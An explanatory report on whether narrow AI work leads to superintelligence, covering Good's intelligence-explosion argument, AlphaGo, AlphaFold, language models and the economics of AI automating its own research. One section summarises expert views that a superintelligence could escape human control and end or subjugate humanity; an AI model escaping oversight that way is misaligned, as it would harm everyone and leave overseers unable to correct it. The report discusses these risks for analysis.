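# Should narrow AI development continue toward superintelligence, and can people manage the result?

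## What narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. For decades researchers mostly built narrow systems, though many hoped for something broader. Since early 2023 companies have released chat models that write, program and reason across many subjects, and several large developers now say they aim to build superintelligence. The old philosophical question of whether this work should continue, and whether people could manage the result, now has practical importance.

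### The definitions and their edges

Engineers train a narrow system for a particular job and have to retrain it for another. The physicist Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a top chess program makes moves no human could foresee (anyone who could foresee them could beat it), but it will do nothing except play chess. With a general-purpose model, the range of things it can do is also uncertain, because such models pick up abilities in training that their makers neither planned nor predicted.

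General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is harder to define. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, avoided the term and asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. According to Aguirre, leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition, so two forecasters who give dates a decade apart may be forecasting different things.

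Superintelligence has at least two definitions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, a system more capable than large organisations of people. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist but not a large laboratory would meet Bostrom's definition but not the paper's. This report uses Bostrom's definition. Calling a system superhuman in one field is a much weaker claim, because it means only that the system far outperforms people in that field.

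### Breadth, skill and freedom to act

Three familiar systems show why it is misleading to use the common picture of AI progress as a single ladder from narrow systems up to superintelligence.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts both as superhuman because Deep Blue outplayed the best human player and AlphaFold predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. Neither system can write a letter. A chat model is far broader, since it can write a letter, explain a protein and play some chess. But for years chat models did most of these tasks less well than a specialist would, and even at their best subject they were far less skilled than Deep Blue was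 at chess or AlphaFold was at predicting protein structures.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) sets out a scale of skill that compares an AI system with people at the same task: a competent system beats more than half of them, an expert system more than 90 per cent, a virtuoso system more than 99 per cent, and a superhuman system all of them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at Go but below competent at everything else.

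Breadth is more contentious. The framework behind that skill scale classes systems only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this two-way split, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative, five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class current AI as narrow. Aguirre thinks that label is misleading for language models because, although developers train them to predict words, predicting words well takes so many different abilities that the resulting models are surprisingly general. Under a two-way split, a system that drafts contracts and debugs software has to be classed as either a narrow tool or the equal of a human mind, whereas a scale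 with degrees can place it between the two.

The remaining property is freedom to act, which researchers usually call autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and they treat it as a separate dimension from generality. AlphaFold has almost none, because it computes a structure when a scientist asks and the scientist decides what to do with it. People call such a system tool AI. A chess program has more, since it chooses every move in pursuit of a win, but only within the game. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes the actions itself. A chat model can be a tool or an agent. By itself it answers questions, but much the same model can carry out a project when connected to a web browser, a file system and a program that keeps feeding its output back to it. Engineers can therefore add freedom to act after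 training with little effort, whereas breadth and skill mostly have to come from the training itself.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires breadth and skill but does not require freedom to act, so a superintelligence could in principle do nothing except answer questions. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three properties, and he proposes that developers stop short of that.

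### Turing's remark and Good's argument

The idea that machines might overtake their makers is about as old as the electronic computer. In a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Fourteen years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the underlying process, in which AI systems design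 and build more capable successors with little or no human work. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes that condition, which many retellings omit.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a careful version of the argument that AI could lead to superintelligence. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a second machine more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the second can be more intelligent than the first. The same step applies to the second machine, and to each one after it. Chalmers splits the argument into three premises, at least one of which a critic has to reject: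 there will be AI at the human level, people or machines will soon extend it beyond that level, and the extended AI will soon lead to something as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

The step most open to attack is the last, because "better" might mean only slightly better, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common way of modelling this. Let A stand for the capability of the best AI system, and let its rate of improvement be

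dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and capability grows exponentially. If r is one half, doubling capability raises the speed of improvement by only about 41 per cent, and growth falls short of exponential. If r is above 1, the curve bends upward until, on paper, it becomes vertical at a finite date. Ord does not expect anything real to reach infinity; some limit would intervene first. He also uses "recursive self-improvement" loosely enough to cover cases where the loop merely speeds research up, or soon fizzles out. When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he was assuming strong feedback, and nothing in his definition guarantees it.

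*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects more bluntly that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good wrote. This is a fair reply to Good's timetable, since he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but a weak one to his argument. He argued that the explosion would follow once a machine was better than people at designing machines, and for nearly all of those sixty years nobody was close to building one. The long wait is therefore evidence that the first such machine is hard to build, but hardly evidence about what would happen afterwards.

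Good's argument might also apply to narrow AI. He began with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his reasoning uses only its skill at designing machines, so a system with that skill and few others might start the same process. It is unclear whether a system could have that skill without many others, since AI research draws on mathematics, programming, judgement about which experiments to run and much else.

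### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

Recent results have made Good's condition a more practical concern. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026: AI runs produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof; AI ported a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks; and AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The computing was expensive, and a machine can check much of the work in these tasks, so one would expect AI to do best at them. A broader measure is the computing power used to train a model, counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. By Aguirre's figures, leading models in early 2025 used roughly 10^25 to 10^26. Genewein and colleagues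 estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient methods, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). Each factor is uncertain, and the product measures the resources put into AI rather than its performance. They also allow that progress may hit limits by the end of the decade. Industry leaders sound less cautious. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The progressive news site Common Dreams reported his statement along with a flat denial from the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein. Both statements are opinions rather than measurements, and Wang has a stake in his because he runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name.

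### Three questions that people run together

Whether work on narrow AI leads to superintelligence is a question of forecasting, whether people should let it is a question of values, and whether they could govern the result is a question of engineering and politics. Good answered all three within a few pages. He thought the superintelligent machine would come and that human survival depended on building it early, and he relied on its docility to keep it under control. A reader can accept any one of these answers and reject the others.

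An argument that superintelligence will be built does not show that it should be. Chalmers qualifies every premise of his argument with "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create further intelligence, such as disaster, disinclination or active prevention. People might decide that superintelligence would be a bad thing and block the research, so his argument, if sound, shows only what will happen if nothing prevents it. Likewise, believing that nobody should build superintelligence does not make it harder to build, and companies or governments that fear a rival will get there first may press on against their own better judgement.

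Experts who expect superintelligence soon still disagree about whether people could control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps. Two largely agree that superintelligence could come within years and would be enormously powerful, but one expects whoever builds it first to control it and so dominate everyone else, while the other expects it to escape human control and end or permanently subjugate humanity. The third camp doubts that AI will be so transformative, though some of its members still fear mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom also found high confidence that superintelligence would follow human-level machines, but very little agreement about whether the outcome would be good for humanity. Its 170 respondents gave a median probability of 75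 per cent that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of human-level machines. When asked how human-level machines would affect humanity, they gave an average probability of 24 per cent to "extremely good" and 18 per cent to "extremely bad". Fewer than a third of those invited replied, and the forecasts are long out of date.

Control has two parts, alignment and oversight. Alignment means making a system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. Oversight means that people, or systems they trust, check and correct what an AI does. Even if researchers solved both, someone could still oppose building superintelligence, because a perfectly obedient one would give the government or company that owned it power that no rival could resist. Prescod-Weinstein already has a similar worry about present-day AI, because she sees the danger in the people who control the software.

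If control instead proved impossible, that would be a strong reason not to build a superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points out that this reasoning assumes great intelligence does not bring goodness with it. A tradition in ethics that goes back to Immanuel Kant holds that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. If that were true of machines, a superintelligence beyond human control might still treat people well. It would be rash to rely on this, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards, and the mistake would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* argues that these stakes justify taking the subject seriously even for someone who thinks a runaway superintelligence very unlikely. This is a persuasive case for studying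 the problem but an incomplete one for any particular remedy, because a ban or a delay also has drawbacks, and weighing them requires some estimate of how likely the disaster is.

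## Go, protein folding and language: when a narrow system stays narrow

Narrow systems that far surpass people have existed for years, so there is a record of how they developed. Google DeepMind removed human knowledge from its game programs step by step until one algorithm could learn dozens of games. AlphaFold became a widely used tool in biology and has only ever predicted the shapes of molecules. Language models began with a task that sounds narrower than either, guessing the next word of a text, and became the broadest AI systems that exist.

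### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can work through every possibility. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search. A neural network is a large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input into a useful output. AlphaGo's policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the program could ignore most of them. Its value network estimated who would win from a given position, which meant the program did not have to play every line to its end.

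This first version depended heavily on human play. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human expert's move 57 per cent of the time, then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself. The company trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, a result that Silver and colleagues say people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

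AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random settings and gave it only the rules and the positions of the stones. The network takes a position and outputs move probabilities **p** and a forecast v of the result. A tree search then uses those outputs to try 1,600 continuations, and the share of visits each move receives becomes a second, usually much better, set of probabilities **π**. The program picks its move from **π** and plays on until the game ends and the rules supply a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's numbers θ to reduce

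l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second penalises a gap between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third keeps the network's weights small so that it does not just memorise its games. An improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target to train on.

Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was playing better than the version that beat Lee, which had trained for months. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to nil. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program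 was beating it within a day. Human examples had given the older method a quick start but seem to have limited how well it could play.

AlphaGo Zero's improvement only slightly resembles the process Good described. The program improved with no human help, but it gained only skill at Go, which is no use in designing learning algorithms. DeepMind's researchers still had to write the next version themselves.

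AlphaGo Zero's method still relied on some knowledge of Go. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection, so the system could turn each training position into eight. It also assumed that games have no draws, and its search settings were tuned to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed these Go-specific features in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and applied the resulting system, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training and Elmo, a leading shogi program, in under two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40.

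DeepMind achieved those training times by using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. But Stockfish had the benefit of decades of human work on evaluating chess positions, and it examined 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80,000. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The network that beat Stockfish could not have played Go, because its inputs and outputs were laid out for a chessboard.

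AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead, because it had to know what position each move would produce. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement too, with a program called MuZero. MuZero converts what it observes into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second component takes the hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the actual board, as long as the predictions used for planning are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games. It also beat the best previous learning program in 42 of 57 Atari video games, after 12 hours of training.

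Engineers can apply a method like this far outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a version that controls video compression. But DeepMind always relied on an environment where the program could practise easily and a clear score of how well it had done. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of Atari play. Most human work offers nothing similar. A hospital, for example, cannot make millions of mistakes to find out what works. Even among games, the method did not directly handle poker, where players hide their cards, and looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

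### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 scientists had found the shapes of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions whose sequences they knew. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35 per cent of human proteins had any entry in the public archive of structures, and many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

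AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and those of related proteins, mostly from other organisms. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the breakthrough, explains why the related sequences help. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, evolution tends to change them together, even if they sit far apart on the chain. Correlated changes across species therefore hint at which parts are in contact. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network combines these hints with a table of every pair of amino acids. It updates the table three amino acids at a time, because the distances between any three points must be consistent. A later stage places each amino acid in space and feeds the draft structure back through the network for refinement. The network outputs a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen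 and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

AlphaFold's main test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years, in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4. The next best method had an error of 2.8. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives a larger error for AlphaFold, about 1.5 ångströms. Part of the difference may arise because Jumper's measure, which gave the 0.96 figure, leaves out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein. AlphaFold was well ahead on either figure, and Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the contest, called its lead astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein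 structure prediction*.

Scientists have used the results widely. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million free predictions, with collections on antibiotic resistance, neglected tropical diseases and viruses that might cause pandemics. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that researchers have used the predictions in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops. The 2024 version of AlphaFold added predictions of how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that in 2026 a collaboration including DeepMind and the chip company NVIDIA added to the database almost two million predicted structures of proteins bound together.

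None of this brought AlphaFold closer to general ability. It does not choose between actions or observe the consequences of a choice, so its training gives it no way to learn to plan. It learns only from data about molecules, and it can reduce its error only by predicting them better. A larger AlphaFold would probably predict structures more accurately, but there is no obvious way it would learn to write a letter. Its range widened between versions only because people decided what it should predict next and gathered the data.

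AlphaFold learned partly from its own output. Jumper and colleagues had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions it rated as reliable, and trained a new network on those together with the experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably, but the task was still to predict protein structures.

They also borrowed an exercise from language research, hiding some of the amino acids in the related sequences and training the network to fill them in. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had learned from text by filling in missing words. The exercise teaches a network about proteins when the data is protein sequences, and about whatever people write about when the data is text.

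### Why predicting words gives breadth

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

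This objective is as narrow as winning at Go, since the model is judged on one number. But reducing that number requires different abilities for different texts. The model needs a fact to continue "the capital of Mongolia is" and arithmetic to continue "17 × 24 =". The last line of a computer program depends on what the earlier lines do, and the last chapter of a detective story depends on who had the key. Much of the early improvement comes from spelling, grammar and common phrases. Once a model has learned those, most of the error it can still remove is in places where a good guess requires knowledge or reasoning. The model uses the same parameters for all of these texts, so training favours whatever helps with many of them at once.

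Text covers so much because people write down so much of what they do. Contracts, case notes, laboratory methods and software are all text, and so are the arguments people have about them. Text also makes a system more flexible to use. AlphaZero's network could only receive a board and return a move, whereas people can give a language model any task they can describe in words, without retraining it. Its output can be a diagnosis, a chess move or a command to another computer.

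Word prediction has limits. A model that predicts what a person would write will reproduce common mistakes, because a mistake is often the most likely next word. Some knowledge also rarely appears in prose, such as the position of every atom in a protein or how it feels to tighten a bolt correctly.

Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, to get past some of these limits. In one form, people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, which turns a program that continues documents into one that follows instructions. In another, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass tests, and training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct results. AlphaGo Zero used the same principle. It learned from the results of its games, so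 human examples did not limit its skill. Aguirre's general rule is that if developers can cleanly define a goal or a measure of success, an AI system can usually learn to achieve it.

AlphaGo Zero could start learning from random play because even a random game of Go ends with a winner. Language models cannot learn mathematics this way, because random text almost never solves a problem and reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. They are therefore trained first to predict words, which enables them to solve some problems, and then with reinforcement learning. The original AlphaGo was trained in the same order, first by imitating people and then by practising.

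Reinforcement learning can also train a model on long tasks in which it searches the web, runs programs and reacts to what it finds. This training adds much of the planning that plain word prediction lacks, and companies have strong commercial reasons to want it.

### What spreads and what stays put

Broad training data seems to matter most. Training for both AlphaFold and BERT included nearly the same fill-in-the-gap exercise, but only BERT, which learned from text, picked up a wide range of abilities. The objective also matters because it determines how much of the data a system has to take in. A model that has to predict every word can safely ignore very little of what it reads, whereas one that read the whole internet only to sort spam from other messages could ignore nearly all of it.

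Freedom to act does not by itself make a system broad. MuZero chose its own moves and planned ahead, yet each trained network played only one game, while a language model that only produces text is still broad. Freedom to act changes the effect a system can have. A mistake by MuZero loses a game of chess, but a broad model with access to a company's computers can make many kinds of mistakes, including some that nobody thought to guard against.

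The other route from narrow to general AI is through the people, methods and equipment that projects share. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, co-founded OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Google uses the same family of chips for its language models as DeepMind used for AlphaZero. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, drawing on reporting by the *Financial Times* in July 2026, says that Google DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year. Some went to projects built around Gemini, Google's general model, and others to specialised work on enzymes, genomics and nuclear fusion. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined a team improving Google's coding models, which can speed up AI research. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, one of Google's main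 rivals in general AI.

So a narrow system can stay narrow while the work on it helps to build general ones, though how much it helps is hard to say. The central ingredients of language models, word prediction and large collections of text, came from research on language and would probably have arrived without AlphaFold. The game programs probably contributed more, because they showed how far practice against a clear score could go beyond human examples. But reinforcement learning is much older than AlphaGo, and others might have applied it to language anyway. Stopping a project like AlphaFold would have set biology back a great deal and would probably have delayed general AI very little.

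### Can specialised AI supply the benefits?

People who oppose building superintelligence often argue that specialised systems can deliver most of what its supporters promise. Aguirre writes that tool AI can transform medicine and speed up scientific discovery, and that people can have the beneficial technologies without AGI. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that narrow AI can help medical research without putting everyone at risk, but they also grant that smarter-than-human AI could cure diseases far sooner, if it were safe. The dispute is therefore largely about speed, and the moral weight of a delayed cure is a separate question.

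AlphaFold is the best evidence for the claim. It solved a fifty-year-old problem with no freedom to act, and its benefits reached anyone with an internet connection. It also had unusual advantages. Biologists had spent decades building the public archive of structures it learned from, and CASP provided a fair test with a clear score. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind had picked the problem because success or failure would be plain. Much of medicine has no comparable archive or clearly scored test. Even within structural biology, Moult says, scientists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. A predicted structure gives a laboratory a better place to start, but the laboratory still has to find a drug and show that it is safe.

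The reply is that general models now do work that people once expected only specialised systems to do. Competition mathematics gives a fairly direct comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. A year later a version of Gemini read the new problems in ordinary English and scored 35, enough for gold. The comparison is imperfect, since the problems were different and DeepMind had given Gemini extra training in mathematics, but the general system did better with less human preparation. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in 2026 support the same conclusion.

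That result can't be applied directly to biology. Mathematics consists of written symbols, and a machine can check many of its proofs, so it suits language models unusually well. Protein structures come from physical measurements, and the two million structures added in 2026 came from AlphaFold. No comparable contest has tested a language model predicting the same proteins by itself. Medical research needs people or machines to find answers in large sets of measurements, and also to read, program and choose experiments. Specialised systems will most likely remain ahead at the first task, while general models do more of the others.

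Google DeepMind's change of direction fits this picture. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its AI for Science team, said that for nine years the strategy had been to give every project one concrete goal, but that this strategy had since "evolved". According to The Decoder, the lab is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of research. This change is better evidence of where the company, which has a general model to sell, expects the best return than of what medicine needs. The AlphaFold team had largely finished its task, and researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of its work.

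A general model can also run a specialised one. An agent might read the literature on a disease, choose a protein, have AlphaFold predict its structure and propose the next experiment. AlphaFold would still be narrow, but the agent would be making the choices that a scientist used to make. A scientist could still make them, so the benefits do not strictly depend on handing them over. It is convincing that specialised AI could bring large medical advances without superintelligence, but much less convincing that they would come just as quickly, because general systems are already taking on the parts of research that people using specialised systems have to do themselves.

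## AI that does AI research

A system that only writes programs is narrow, but every AI system is a program, so one skilled enough at programming could help build a broader successor, which AlphaFold could not do. Programming is therefore the narrow skill most likely to lead to superintelligence, through the loop that Good described in 1965. Economists and AI researchers have since worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI now does.

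### How the loop works

Building a new language model involves many small jobs. Researchers choose an idea, write code for it, try it on small models, study the results, and combine the ideas that worked in one large training run. AI agents now help with most of this. A researcher describes a change, and an agent writes the code, starts the experiment, fixes it when it crashes and summarises the outcome. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that people also increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code.

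Models also contribute to training directly. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves algorithms, including those for training the models it runs on. In the same article, an OpenAI researcher said GPT-5 foreshadowed a loop in which each model helps generate training data for the next. Researchers give each new model the same tasks, and if it does them better, the next one should arrive sooner.

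Narrow systems were already doing some of this work years ago. Ord mentions two, each of which sped up one step and left people to do the rest. A 2016 system learned better ways to adjust a network's numbers during training. A 2022 system, which DeepMind adapted from AlphaZero, found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network.

AI agents can now do many steps in a row. METR, a research organisation that tests leading models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Clark puts this at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Tests like these tend to use tasks that a machine can easily check. Charles Foster of METR told Transformer in 2025 that there was a big gap between one such benchmark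 and what AI research would require.

### When progress speeds up

The standard model of the loop rests on two assumptions. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much AI can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it. Then

S = E^r

where r is what Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call the returns to research. If doubling the effort doubles the software level, r is 1. If it quadruples the software level, r is 2.

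The other assumption is that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the research effort added each month rises in proportion to S.

For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a total that is larger by that same factor, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. But the software is now twice as good, and the AI researchers get through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

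2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.2, this comes to about 0.89, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, it comes to about 1.19, and progress slows down. The difference looks small but builds up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, which would make the software about a thousand times better, would take a little over six years if r is 1.2, ten years if r is exactly 1, and almost twenty-five years if r is 0.8. (This r is a different number from the exponent in Ord's equation, although both separate speeding up from slowing down at 1. An r of 1.2 here corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17 in his.)

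The value of r is very uncertain. Economists designed this kind of model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but a company with automated researchers might multiply its workforce many times over. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That would immediately make progress much faster, whatever the value of r, but r determines whether progress would then keep accelerating.

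The formula also treats improvement as continuous, but a new model cannot help with research until someone has trained it. Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the "generation time". He shows that the growth curve can become vertical, even in theory, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. He expects a period of very rapid growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

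### Computing, experiments and other limits

Twice as many AI researchers would probably not do twice as much useful research, because they would have to share the chips they need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

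A small change to the formula allows for this. Suppose doubling the software level multiplies research effort by 2^s, where s is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the previous one, so progress speeds up only if r × s is greater than 1. With r at 1.2 and s at 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the previous one, so progress slows down, whereas it would have sped up under the original formula. At this value of r, progress speeds up only if s is above about 0.83.

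Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing that experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them. This is a good reply where small experiments reliably predict the results of a large training run. But Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useful only when a company has enough computing to exploit it. If the number of chips stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however many good ideas the agents had.

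AI also helps with some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, then stays there until AI can improve the other. Some parts also have a natural limit. Code that already gets 50 per cent of what a chip can do can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that stall at the next bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's model Claude produced more code, the time people needed to review it became the bottleneck.

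Revenue from better models can loosen some of these limits by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year. This wider feedback loop is slower because it requires building factories and power supplies, and it depends on public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

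Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might leave AI narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to improve algorithms from the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the first has to feed back into research. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that a machine can check, but slowly at everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. More efficient code does not by itself give a model broader data to learn from, such as records of what happens in hospitals or factories.

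A system that is good only at AI research might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Cunningham and colleagues say either discovery could quickly make narrow progress broad. Progress in programming could lead to superintelligence this way, but nobody has shown that such a discovery is either close or impossible.

### What the laboratories report

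Most figures on how much AI research is now done by AI come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic published its main figures in *When AI builds itself* in mid-2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

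These figures measure the volume of code, which can grow much faster than research does. An agent may write longer programs than a person would, or programs nobody would have bothered to write before. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the company has shown only faster coding, entirely under human control.

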